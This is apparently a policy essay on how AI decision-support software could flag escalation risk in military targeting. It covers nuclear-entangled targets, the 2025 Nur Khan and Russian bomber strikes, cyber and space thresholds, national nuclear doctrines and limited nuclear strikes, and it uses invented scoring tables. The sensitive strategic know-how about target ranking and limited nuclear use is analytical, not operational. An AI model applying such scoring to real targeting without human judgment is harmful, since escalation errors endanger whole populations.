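Planners have a sound military reason to attack systems that also serve nuclear forces. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) calls these "incidental attacks" because they are meant to weaken conventional operations and weaken nuclear command as a side effect. A transmitter that carries orders to every submarine is a more valuable target than one that serves a single squadron. A program that scores targets by their contribution to the enemy's operations will therefore tend to rank shared systems near the top.

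Suppose the fighting spreads after the strike on the battery, and the officer asks the program for the three best targets. The program multiplies each target's value to the rival's conventional operations, rated out of 100, by the chance that a strike would destroy it. The numbers are invented.

| Target | Value | Chance of destroying it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range radar | 90 | 0.9 | 81 |
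| Naval transmitter | 95 | 0.8 | 76 |
| Mobile-missile garrison | 85 | 0.8 | 68 |
| Patrol-ship harbour | 70 | 0.9 | 63 |
| Anti-ship missile depot | 75 | 0.8 | 60 |
| Fuel depot | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |

The program correctly recommends the radar, the transmitter and the garrison, which are the best targets by the measure it received. But the radar also warns of nuclear attack, the transmitter probably communicates with the rival's nuclear missile submarines, and some missiles in the garrison may carry nuclear warheads. Together, the three strikes would look much like the start of an attempt to disarm the rival.

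For each target, an entanglement check estimates the chance that it serves nuclear forces and, if it does, how much of a nuclear function the rival would lose in a strike on it. Multiplying the two estimates gives an expected loss.

| Target | Chance of a nuclear role | Loss if it has one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range radar | 90% | 50% of missile warning | 45% |
| Naval transmitter | 60% | 70% of submarine links | 42% |
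| Mobile-missile garrison | 50% | 5% of land-based warheads | 2.5% |
| Patrol-ship harbour | 2% | 5% of submarine support | 0.1% |
| Anti-ship missile depot | 10% | 5% of warhead storage | 0.5% |
| Fuel depot | None suspected | None | 0% |

If officials set the limit at 10 per cent, the check flags the radar and the transmitter. The garrison needs a separate rule, because destroying nuclear warheads may cross a threshold for the rival even if it has many others. The check should therefore also flag any target with a substantial chance of containing warheads. The three targets that pass have a combined score of 177, compared with 225 for the original three, so avoiding every flagged target would reduce the military effect by about a fifth. The officer can now weigh that loss against the added nuclear risk, a trade-off that the original ranking did not show.

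A simpler program could subtract a penalty from the scores of shared systems. The penalty would have to exceed 27 points to rank the radar below the fuel depot, but nobody can say how many points of military value a risk of nuclear war is worth. In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton warns that decisions driven by numbers tend to neglect this risk because nobody can credibly quantify it. A separate warning is better than a penalty, which a large enough military value could cancel without the officer noticing.

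The check should also cover the whole target list and the targets already hit. Losing the radar would look worse to the rival if the transmitter had gone silent the night before. In their questions about disarming strikes, Mazarr and colleagues ask how an option would look in combination with other actions.

### The strikes of May and June 2025

Two attacks in 2025 came close to the situations that Posen and Acton describe. On 10 May, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. On 1 June, Ukraine launched drones from lorries deep inside Russia and destroyed or damaged bombers at several bases. Russia had used such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but some also belong to its nuclear forces. Pakistan and Russia retaliated with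 conventional weapons. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on the day of the Nur Khan strike.

The check would have flagged both attacks, for different reasons. In the Ukrainian case, the targets' nuclear role was certain, but the attack did not hit Russia's land-based missiles and submarines, which carry most of its deterrent. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, so Moscow had little reason to interpret the attack as the start of a disarming strike.

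India's strike did no known damage to Pakistan's nuclear forces but was easier to misread than Ukraine's attack. India has nuclear weapons, and Pakistani leaders had very little time to work out whether the missiles were aimed at the air base or at the nuclear headquarters. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that one was planned. The conflicting statements may have been a signal or just confusion. A program that measured only damage would have ranked Ukraine's attack as more dangerous, but the risk of misreading suggests that India's strike was.

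The outcomes show that a government can absorb such a strike without using nuclear weapons, as Kroenig and Massa would expect, but two cases are too few to show how large the risk was. If each strike had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, both would still have passed without it 81 per cent of the time (0.9² = 0.81). About 150 similar strikes would have to pass without nuclear use to rule out a 2 per cent risk with 95 per cent confidence. Governments also choose when to attack, and India and Ukraine presumably went ahead because they judged the danger tolerable. A program recommending strikes in a larger war would not always be working in such favourable conditions. Neither attack was part of a long campaign between major nuclear powers, which is the kind of war Talmadge worries about.

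A flag would have been correct in both cases, because a flag is a warning of risk, not a prediction of nuclear use. But it would not have settled whether to attack. Ukraine was trying to stop bombers that were attacking its cities, so its government could reasonably have gone ahead despite the warning. India could have struck other air bases, so its officials would have needed to ask what hitting this one added.

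### Checking for roles that states keep secret

The 2025 cases were easier than most because the targets' nuclear roles were public. States often conceal which bunkers hold warheads and which cables carry launch orders, so the check usually has to rely on suspected nuclear roles.

Suppose a rival has 400 military targets, of which 40 serve nuclear forces. If the check catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the rest, it flags 36 targets correctly and 108 by mistake, so only a quarter of the flags are correct. If software excluded every flagged target from its recommendations, it would remove 36 per cent of the list and probably a larger share of its military value, since systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces tend to score high. Talmadge doubts that an American president would spare Chinese bases while missiles from them were killing American troops.

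A ban would also encourage governments to entangle their conventional and nuclear forces. A government that knew its enemy's software avoided suspected nuclear sites could protect its conventional missiles by parking them beside nuclear ones. Some American analysts suspect that China already mixes the two to deter attacks. Chinese experts generally deny this, but Acton quotes Li Bin and Tong Zhao, who think Beijing has found mixing them useful and is now reluctant to separate them.

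Raising the threshold for flagging a target can also hide risk that accumulates across a plan. If a plan includes 20 targets, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a hidden nuclear role, the chance that at least one has such a role is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). A 20 per cent threshold would flag none of them. The software should therefore report the risk for the whole plan even when no single target is flagged.

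Grading the warnings by consequence would keep their number manageable. A weak suspicion about one of fifty missile garrisons could go into a note, while the same suspicion about the only transmitter for a submarine fleet should go to a senior official. The grade should also reflect the rival's plans, since attacks on its warning systems are more dangerous if it intends to launch on warning, a policy that Acton thought China was considering.

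The nearest existing proposal, in Acton's *Is It a Nuke?*, is for human staff. It recommends that American officials receive a formal escalation-risk assessment, much like the legal assessments they already receive, before they authorise strikes with or against weapons that might be nuclear. Civilian strategists and intelligence experts would prepare it, and the analysts would state how confident they were about each weapon's role. Software could draft this assessment for every target on a list, but the confidence rating has to come from the underlying intelligence. Analysts tend to keep their first label for a weapon and read later evidence as confirming it. A program that stored only the label "conventional" would preserve that mistake, so it should also store the evidence and the date, and reopen the question when new reports conflict with that evidence.

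## Thresholds in cyberspace and outer space

The officer could try to avoid entangled targets by choosing an option that doesn't involve explosives. A cyber operation might shut down the battery's radar for a night, or a jammer might cut the satellite link between the battery and its headquarters. Neither has an agreed place on an escalation ladder, though both look mild. Mazarr and colleagues worked partly for the US Army's space and missile defence command, but they left cyber conflict out of their discussion of escalation because attribution and retaliation work so differently in cyberspace.

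Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, lists what makes a threshold strong, including agreed definitions, long precedent, costly public commitments and acts that are overt and have direct effects. Thresholds in cyberspace and outer space often have none of these. A jammed satellite may work again in an hour, so its owner can't tell at first whether the loss is permanent. The owner also may not know who caused it, or whether the satellite simply failed. In cyberspace, spying and attacking often require the same access, and a contributor to an Atlantic Council discussion observed that the operator's intent may be the only difference between them. Precedents are also scarce, since no state has yet destroyed another's satellite.

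### Effects or means

A threshold can depend on an act's effects or on the means used. Invading a country crosses an effects-based threshold, whatever weapons the invader carries. The nuclear firebreak is means-based, because using even a very small nuclear weapon would cross it. Malware that wrecks a power station is equivalent to a bomb that does the same damage if cyber thresholds depend on effects, but it is a lesser act if they depend on means.

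Schneider points out that American strategy needs two thresholds. The United States wants to disrupt hackers abroad without provoking a violent response, and it also wants to deter major cyberattacks by threatening to respond violently itself. A rule that no cyberattack justifies violence would make disruption less likely to provoke violence, but it would undermine deterrence. She would put the upper threshold at attacks with violent effects on American citizens, infrastructure or nuclear capabilities.

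Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested which kind of threshold Americans apply. They published the full study in 2019, having described the experiment earlier on Good Authority, a political science website. Almost 1,100 US citizens, recruited through an online labour market, read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. Kreps and Schneider varied the severity of the damage and whether the attacker used a cyberattack, air strikes or nuclear weapons. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliating with air strikes was 42 per cent after a cyberattack, 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one.

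If only effects mattered, the three figures should have been about the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may not be able to imagine a cyberattack on that scale, or may find it less frightening without visible bombs. Respondents may also have doubted that anyone could identify the attacker. Effects still matter, though. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) cites surveys in which people supported retaliation for cyberattacks that caused casualties but preferred restraint after election interference. A program would probably overstate the risk of retaliation if it scored a cyber option only by its damage, but it would miss the deadly options if it treated them all as mild.

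These views also come from members of the public, who don't decide whether to order air strikes. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy about attacks that a state could deny because it used cyber means or a proxy. The cadets were more likely to want an escalatory response to these attacks than to undeniable ones, but the responses they chose were less intense. Software should therefore estimate the likelihood and severity of retaliation separately. Suppose a deniable act has a 60 per cent chance of provoking retaliation of severity 10, and an open act has a 30 per cent chance of provoking retaliation of severity 20. Both have an expected severity of 6, but an official who could tolerate a severity of 10 and not 20 would need to distinguish between them.

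### Whether cyber operations relieve pressure

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) treats this and Russia's response after Turkey shot down one of its warplanes in 2015 as cases of a state using cyber operations in place of force. Both cases resemble the officer's situation, and neither led to war.

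*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019), a Cato Institute paper, found that cyber operations had not so far led to escalation, but warned that a more aggressive American policy could change this. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), studies using historical data, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. Most cyberattacks do too little damage to make a crisis worse, and governments can more easily ignore them because they are bloodless and secret.

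This evidence has a selection problem. A president who has just called off an air strike is already trying to avoid a war, so that restraint may explain both the choice of a cyberattack and the calm that followed. In Ukraine, where Russia was willing to fight, cyber operations have accompanied missile strikes rather than replaced them. There is also no recorded militarised crisis in which two nuclear-armed peers used cyber operations against each other. For that reason, the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* advises policymakers against expecting cyber operations to provide an off-ramp in a crisis between the United States and China.

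Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that whether cyber capabilities escalate a conflict depends on the political situation. In fairly peaceful times, these capabilities can reduce tensions by giving governments an alternative to force. When war seems close, they can increase tensions, because cyber capabilities work best as a surprise and each side may want to use them first. If Healey and Jervis are right, decades of mild cyber incidents are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis, when a decision-support system would matter most.

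Cyber operations can also spread further than the attackers planned. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread through company networks around the world and disrupted the shipping firm Maersk. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia and imposed sanctions, which fits the view that governments tolerate a lot in cyberspace. But none of them was in a military confrontation with Russia at the time.

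### An order of acts in space

Escalation in space can begin without killing anyone, which may make it tempting. Mazarr and colleagues add that satellites are easier to attack than to defend because they follow predictable paths and are hard to hide. In a conflict between two major space powers, the incentive to strike first could be unusually strong. The acts below are listed roughly from mild to severe.

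| Act | What happens | Can the attacker undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming or spoofing | A transmitter drowns out or imitates a satellite's signals | Yes, by switching off the transmitter |
| Dazzling | A laser temporarily blinds a satellite's sensor | Usually, but a strong beam can cause permanent damage |
| Close approach | A satellite manoeuvres near another | Yes, by moving away |
| Seizing or moving | A satellite grapples another or pushes it out of its orbit | Sometimes |
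| Destruction | A missile or another satellite breaks up the target | No, and the debris can last for decades |

Closely approaching a satellite ranks above jamming it, even though the approach itself does no harm, because the satellite's owner can't tell an inspection from the start of an attack and may have little time to react. The ranking depends on what an act might lead to as well as what it does. It is only a rough guide, since jamming a military communications satellite during a battle could matter far more than destroying an old weather satellite.

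In space, there may already be a threshold between non-destructive and destructive attacks. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries and finds that only non-destructive counterspace methods are in use in active conflicts. Iran, for example, has greatly expanded its jamming and spoofed signals of the Starlink satellite network. The threshold looks like the kind of simple line that Schelling thought enemies could recognise without negotiating, but it is new and few states have had a strong reason to cross it.

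Recent announcements will test thresholds in outer space. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, acknowledged for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit, which he said defend American forces. West (2026) notes in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* that American doctrine defines their mission, "space control", to include offensive operations too. In December the American commander in the Pacific disclosed that China had used a weapon from space for the first time, in a missile-defence test it had tried to conceal (Arete News, *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes*, 2026).

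### How governments judged four shoot-downs

Four states have destroyed their own satellites with missiles since 2007. Mazarr and colleagues describe how differently other governments reacted.

| Shoot-down | Altitude | Debris | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | 863 km | 79% of tracked pieces expected to stay in orbit until about 2108 | Washington condemned it |
| United States, 2008 | About 240 km | Expected to fall within weeks | Russia and China called it a disguised weapons test |
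| India, 2019 | 300 km (India's figure) | India expected it to fall within weeks, which some experts doubted | American officials worried about the debris |
| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | Expected to last for years, endangering two space stations | Wide condemnation, but China and India were slow to comment |

The American case shows that explaining a strike may achieve little. A spy satellite had failed soon after launch and was about to fall to Earth with some 1,100 pounds of toxic fuel. President George W. Bush insisted on openness, so officials announced beforehand that they planned to shoot it down because of the fuel, and American embassies prepared to answer questions. A Navy ship then hit the satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor. Moscow and Beijing dismissed the explanation and quoted American experts who doubted that the fuel was dangerous.

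The American shoot-down in 2008 had the mildest effects of the four, or close to it, but because it used a ship's missile-defence system, it suggested that any ship with the same system could attack satellites. The roles were reversed in 2010, when China described a missile interception as a defensive test and Washington considered it another anti-satellite test. Mazarr and colleagues think secrecy might have made the reaction to the 2008 shoot-down worse, so the announcement was probably still worth making. They advise avoiding dual-use technology where a rival could easily assume the worst. Software should treat advance notice as reducing the risk of misreading, but should not remove a warning just because a notice has gone out.

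Governments also disagree about which acts to restrict. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from Earth. Later that year the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining. According to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* (2026), the United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, but it has never written that restraint into law. Russia and China have instead proposed a treaty against weapons in space. Their 2008 proposals did not cover ground-launched missiles, the kind China had used the year before. After its 2021 test, Russia said it had acted within international law.

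The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that a ban on tests that create debris would benefit every state that uses space. The debris is a hazard to them all. Of the 6,904 pieces that the Secure World Foundation counts from tests by the four states that have conducted them, 2,773 are still in orbit.

### Four flags for cyber and space options

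A program could check each option for features that make it harder to contain. It would flag an option that:

- has effects the attacker cannot undo
- could spread beyond its target
- affects systems that civilians depend on to live
- leaves the attacker unable to show the adversary what it did not intend.

An effect should count as reversible only if the attacker can end it and the victim can then return to its earlier condition before suffering lasting harm. Malware that locks files and later releases them might qualify, but malware that erases them doesn't unless the victim has copies. A satellite may recover fully after an hour of jamming, but if an air raid took place in that hour, the jamming helped cause irreversible losses. The program therefore has to assess the whole plan. Reversible options also carry a risk, because officials may use them more freely and the victim may not know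 at the time that the effects will end.

Suppose the officer is considering two options. One is to use malware to switch off a substation for six hours, which would cut power to the battery and a nearby town. The other is to dazzle a military imaging satellite whenever it passes over the disputed water during the next day.

| Flag | Switching off the substation | Dazzling the satellite |
|---|---|---|
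| Irreversible | Yes, if equipment fails or a hospital patient dies | Only if the beam damages the sensor |
| Spreads | Possibly, through the malware or a wider blackout | Unlikely |
| Civilian life | Yes, the town's hospital and water pumps need power | No, if only the military relies on the satellite |
| Limits hard to show | Yes | Yes |

The substation option raises up to four flags and the satellite option one or two. The last flag applies to both, for different reasons. To prove that the malware would stop after six hours, the officer's government would have to reveal the code, and the rival could then block it. Cyber capabilities often lose their value once disclosed, as an article in War on the Rocks explains. While its satellite is dazzled, the rival can't use it to see what is happening below and may suspect that the officer's side is hiding preparations for an attack. If the satellite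 also helps to warn of nuclear attack, the entanglement check also applies.

A private message could limit the second risk by stating which area the laser will cover and when it will stop. But sending it would also mean admitting responsibility, and the rival's government might then find it harder not to respond. The flags can't determine whether the lower risk justifies admitting responsibility. Their result is also uncertain for a commercial satellite that carries both military orders and emergency calls, because the harm to civilians depends on what other communication links those civilians have.

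### Access placed before a crisis

The flags are least useful for an operation that has not yet disrupted anything. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of preparing in a similar way to disrupt American energy, water and transport systems. Such code has no effect until someone uses it, so it raises neither of the first two flags. It sits in a system that civilians depend on but has not harmed them. Only the last flag clearly applies, because the intruder has no convincing way to show that it is only spying.

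It is also unclear when a decision-support system should warn about code planted in a rival's network. Under RAND's definition, the intrusion is not escalation as long as the rival doesn't know about it and the intruder considers it routine. If the rival finds the code during a crisis, the conflict may escalate that day even though nobody has done anything new. Warning whenever code is planted would flag a great deal of ordinary espionage, but waiting until someone activates it would miss the danger that the rival finds it first.

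That danger is greater in a crisis, even if the code is the same. If spying and preparing an attack would leave identical traces, the rival can't use them to tell which is happening and has to rely on what it already believed. A government that would put the chance of attack preparation at 5 per cent in a quiet year might put it at 50 per cent after the loss of the patrol aircraft. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that analysts worry most about a state discovering an intrusion into its nuclear command networks during a crisis.

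Removing the code is not clearly safer, since the removal might alert the rival and would deprive the intruder of a source of intelligence. The officer's software may have no record of the access, because intelligence agencies restrict knowledge of it to very few people. The software could then rate an armed escort as low risk on the day the rival discovers the code. Only an official who knows about the access can add a warning about that risk.

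## Different national thresholds and limited nuclear strikes to end a war

The officer's software must also account for what the rival government has said would lead it to use nuclear weapons. Most nuclear-armed states announce some conditions, but these conflict with one another, and several governments deliberately keep theirs vague.

### What each government says

| State | When it says it might use nuclear weapons | What it leaves open |
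|---|---|---|
| Russia | After an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territory | Which threats are critical |
| China | Only after a nuclear attack | The size of its reply |
| India | After a nuclear attack, and possibly after a major chemical or biological one | Which chemical or biological attacks |
| Pakistan | If it cannot stop an Indian conventional attack | Where that point lies |
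| France | If a state attacks its vital interests | What those interests are |
| United States | In extreme circumstances, which could include major non-nuclear attacks | Which attacks |
| United Kingdom | In extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies | When, how and on what scale |

Russia's text is the most detailed. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists three conditions beyond those in the table: reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that crosses the Russian border, and actions against infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. An attacker could meet any of them without using a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*,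 the 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state", a stricter condition than the 2024 version's.

A program that took these conditions literally would predict nuclear use too often. Ukrainian troops were holding part of Russia's Kursk region when President Putin approved the text in November 2024, and Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 arguably met the condition about infrastructure. Russia answered with conventional weapons. The conditions state when Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons, not when it will use them, and they are also a message to other governments. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, describes the text as an attempt to intimidate NATO states out of supporting Ukraine and says it was unlikely to raise the risk of nuclear use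 in that war.

China, by contrast, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" in the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The same words appear in the 2019 policy reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). Nobody can verify such a pledge in advance. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, discusses the pledge alongside an American intelligence claim that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. More missiles are compatible with the pledge, because some must survive an attack for China to retaliate, but they would also make the pledge easier to break.

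India also promises no first use. Its 2003 doctrine reserves nuclear weapons for retaliation against a nuclear attack on its territory or on Indian forces anywhere, though it keeps the option of using them in response to a major chemical or biological attack. Pakistan has never published a full doctrine. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who then managed its arsenal, told two Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. A naval blockade could therefore warrant a warning about nuclear escalation if the rival is Pakistan, but it would not cross any nuclear threshold China has declared.

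France, Britain and the United States deliberately keep their nuclear thresholds ambiguous. In his March 2026 speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron said that France has deliberately never spelled out its vital interests and that its red lines cannot be legible. An attacker who knew exactly where those lines lay could safely go right up to them. The United States sought to "retain some ambiguity" for similar reasons in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, and the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) urges Washington to keep that position. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, the Pentagon is conducting a less formal nuclear strategy review in 2026, but officials have confirmed that the declared policy will not change. Software that compares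 options with published thresholds must not treat an act as safe just because no text mentions it.

### Chinese war control

Chinese military writers have their own theory of how to keep a war within limits. CNA (2016) studied more than two dozen of their works and found that they seldom use the term "escalation control", writing instead about "war control", "crisis control" and "war termination". RAND judged in 2008 that Chinese thinking on escalation was still undeveloped, but *War Control* (2017), published by the American think tank CNAS, revisited that judgement using newer writings.

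The central idea in the Chinese texts is "effective control", which Mazarr and colleagues divide into four tasks: shaping the situation in peacetime, controlling a crisis, curbing a war and winning it. Under this approach, commanders should control a war's aims, means, scale, pace, timing and area, and end it with fairly small losses on terms that suit China. Western escalation management focuses more on how the two sides interact. In *Dancing with the Bear*, Morgan (2012) proposes that leaders work out each side's stakes and thresholds, keep the fighting within them, and define victory in a way that allows for compromise. Success depends partly on the adversary's restraint, whereas the Chinese approach relies more on planning and holding the initiative.

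The two approaches can lead to opposite advice. Chinese doctrine calls for restraint but also for a fast, violent opening attack on the systems that let an enemy's forces work together. Some Chinese analysts think that crippling an enemy's satellites and computer networks early would give China escalation dominance without provoking a wider war. The United States and Russia use some of those systems to command their nuclear forces. A model instructed to "control the war situation" might recommend the attack to keep the war short, while a model built on RAND's definition of escalation would flag it as escalatory.

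Mazarr and colleagues find that Chinese writers overlook the chance that the enemy would see such attacks as a reason to escalate. CNA, however, noticed growing awareness in parts of the Chinese military that accidental or inadvertent escalation can lead to conflict. How Chinese leaders would apply these ideas is hard to predict because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

Chinese doctrine also includes conventional warning strikes. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, recommends limited strikes and information attacks to make an adversary see the danger and stop. It gives the example of China's 1958 shelling of Jinmen, an island held by the government on Taiwan, and credits the shelling with deterring the United States.

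### "Escalate to de-escalate"

The nuclear version of the warning shot, known as "escalate to de-escalate," is limited nuclear use, or the threat of it, meant to make the other side stop. American officials have often described this as Russian strategy. If they are right, a model advising one of Russia's opponents should sharply raise its estimate of the risk of a nuclear strike once Russia starts losing.

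If war breaks out, one aim of Russia's official nuclear deterrence policy is to end the fighting "on terms acceptable to the Russian Federation" and its allies. The policy also allows the president to tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons, has decided to use them or has done so, which could help to present a strike as a message. Russian military writings are more explicit. According to Mazarr and colleagues, they describe a nuclear demonstration, or one or a few strikes with shorter-range nuclear weapons, in a regional war against a coalition.

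Sceptics can cite the same official text, which calls nuclear use an "extreme and compelled measure" and does not list losing a war abroad among the conditions for it. Ross (2018), in *Time to Terminate Escalate to De-Escalate*, accepts that Russia may have plans for such a strike but thinks "escalate to de-escalate" misrepresents its strategy. He prefers the term "escalation control", meaning that Russia uses many tools, most of them non-nuclear, to keep a conflict at a level it can accept. For example, when Russia sent advanced air-defence missiles to Syria in 2015 and 2016, the risk of a direct clash led the Pentagon to avoid sustained action of its own against Syrian government forces. Ross warns that people who think only about a nuclear strike will miss such moves and may wrongly conclude that Russia is eager to use nuclear weapons early.

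The dispute is partly about what counts as a doctrine. Officers can plan a limited strike that their president has not approved, and the published text is consistent with both views. A model should therefore treat such a strike as a possible Russian choice in a losing war, not as a decision Russia has already made. Governments are already acting on their own judgments about the issue. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that in August 2026 American officials presented additional tactical nuclear weapons partly as a response to those of adversaries, and that one official said the aim was to "raise the threshold" for an adversary considering nuclear use.

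The idea did not originate in Russia. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that Washington might try "to terminate a war on favorable terms" by threatening further attacks with its remaining nuclear forces. Ross explains that this was a plan for limited nuclear strikes if NATO's conventional forces could not stop a Soviet attack. NATO's 1967 strategy included a nuclear demonstration among its options for deliberate escalation.

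France still keeps a similar option. According to the Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, if a state misjudged France's vital interests and attacked, France could carry out a single nuclear strike to show that the conflict had changed in nature and to make the attacker give up. The strike is optional, and France would not repeat it. Macron called it a last chance to restore deterrence.

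French officials would object to the comparison with Russia, with some justification. Their doctrine rules out nuclear use for conquest, coercion or military advantage. It also rejects a graduated nuclear response, implying that an attacker who ignored the warning would face a far larger strike. A limited Russian strike, by contrast, might protect land that Russia had seized. These differences concern the purpose of the war and what follows the strike, but in all three cases the strike is meant to work by making the adversary fear the next one.

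### The argument for a limited strike

The case for such a strike can be set out in four steps:

1. Limited nuclear use shows that the attacker is resolved to go further.
2. The adversary reads the strike as limited.
3. The adversary has less at stake in the war than the attacker.
4. The adversary therefore stops.

The first premise is doubtful because a small strike can also make a government look timid. If it fires one weapon at an empty stretch of sea, its adversary may conclude that it is afraid to do more. In the war game that Richard and Peters described, Red's first few low-yield weapons did not stop Blue from supporting its partner. In Payne's tournament, the other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. France's refusal to repeat its warning is one answer, since a second warning would suggest that the first was a bluff. But if the warning failed, a French president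 would have to choose between a much larger strike and backing down.

The second premise may have to hold within minutes. Officers can count incoming missiles on radar, but they cannot see what the attacker will launch next. Russia's conditions for nuclear use include a ballistic missile launch of any size, and Mazarr and colleagues report that in 2018 Putin described a policy of retaliating before finding out whether the incoming warheads were nuclear. A NATO missile meant as a warning could therefore meet Russia's condition before it landed. Russian demonstrations have a similar weakness because they work only if the adversary notices them and understands how serious Russia means them to be. A patrol by dual-capable bombers, for example, is easy to misread.

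An adversary may also announce that it will answer even a small nuclear strike with a large one. In its doctrine, India promises "massive" retaliation, even if Pakistan uses one short-range nuclear weapon against Indian tanks on Pakistani soil. Pakistan may doubt that India would destroy Pakistani cities over a few tanks and lose its own cities in return, but a limited strike meant to end the war would work only if Pakistan were right.

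Two enemies cannot both be right about the third premise. If they claim the same province, each may believe that it cares more about the province, which gives each the same argument for striking. A strike also raises the adversary's stake, because giving in would show other states that one nuclear weapon is enough to make it retreat. The United States was much stronger than North Vietnam when it bombed the country as a warning, but North Vietnam had more at stake and fought on.

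Morgan reports that from the late 1990s onwards, more and more Pentagon war games ended in uncontrolled escalation, even though their scenarios called only for limited American intervention against much weaker opponents. Analysts first blamed aggressive enemy teams or futuristic weapons, but the escalation recurred with different players and scenarios. Although this is only indirect evidence about nuclear warnings, it suggests that the stronger side can badly misjudge whether a war will stay limited.

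Even if all three premises are true, the adversary may not stop. It needs terms it can accept, and the attacker may accept only terms that amount to surrender. Japan surrendered soon after the only nuclear attacks in history, but it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, had almost lost the war and faced a Soviet invasion of Manchuria in the same week. Nuclear threats offer slightly better evidence, since China agreed to talks in 1969 after Soviet threats, though only after several false alarms.

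Premises that each seem likely can still produce an unlikely conclusion. Suppose a staff rates the three at 80, 70 and 60 per cent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and thinks an adversary that meets all three would stop nine times out of ten. The chance that the strike works as intended is then:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30

A model should report the separate estimates as well as the total, because the failures are not equally dangerous. The adversary may keep fighting if the first premise fails, but it may launch everything it has if the second does.

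### Whether such a strike is always reckless

Nuclear first use against a nuclear-armed state always carries a grave and known risk, so whether it is reckless depends on the stakes and on whether a safer option exists. Some people would call any such use reckless.

On the stakes alone, the same limited strike can be reckless for one state and defensible for another. Suppose half of all misreadings of such a strike would lead to disaster. With the modest stakes used earlier (*V* = *C* = 10 and *D* = 1,000), Powell's limit is about 2 per cent, so the chance of a misreading must be no more than about 4 per cent. A state facing conquest might set *V* and *C* at 200. Its limit would then be 400 ÷ 1,200, or 33 per cent, and it could accept a 67 per cent chance of a misreading. If the strike had only an even chance of working when no disaster followed, that state's limit would fall to 20 per cent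 and the acceptable chance of a misreading to 40 per cent.

A state facing conquest still has to consider safer options than a limited nuclear strike. The French ministry notes that the president can change the alert level of nuclear forces, visibly or discreetly, and that conventional forces would have to act at the same time to prevent uncontrolled escalation. A private threat or an offer of terms could also convey part of the strike's message, and a government can withdraw either one. If these steps would achieve about as much as the strike, the strike is reckless however high the stakes.

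A strike is reckless if it depends on a premise that officials had good reason to doubt, such as a belief that India would ignore its own doctrine, and if that doubt raises the risk above what the stakes justify. It can be reckless even if it succeeds, and a premise turning out to be false does not by itself make it reckless. A government that counts lasting damage to the nuclear firebreak in *D* will accept less risk.

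### Three ways to set the thresholds

Software has to apply some standard even when governments disagree this much. If nobody specifies one, the model will use whatever standard it learned in training. For example, the models in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues chose nuclear options three times as often for North Korea as for the United States.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, North and South, both claim an inhabited island. North has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. South says it may use them if a conventional attack critically threatens its territory. In one version of the war North is losing the island, and in another South is. The losing side's staff asks its AI model to rank ways to make the other side stop, including a conventional counterattack on the island and a single nuclear strike at sea.

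| Specification | North asks | South asks |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all states: never recommend nuclear first use | Withholds the strike | Withholds the strike, against South's doctrine |
| Thresholds relative to the adversary's doctrine | Flags the strike and the counterattack | Flags only the strike |
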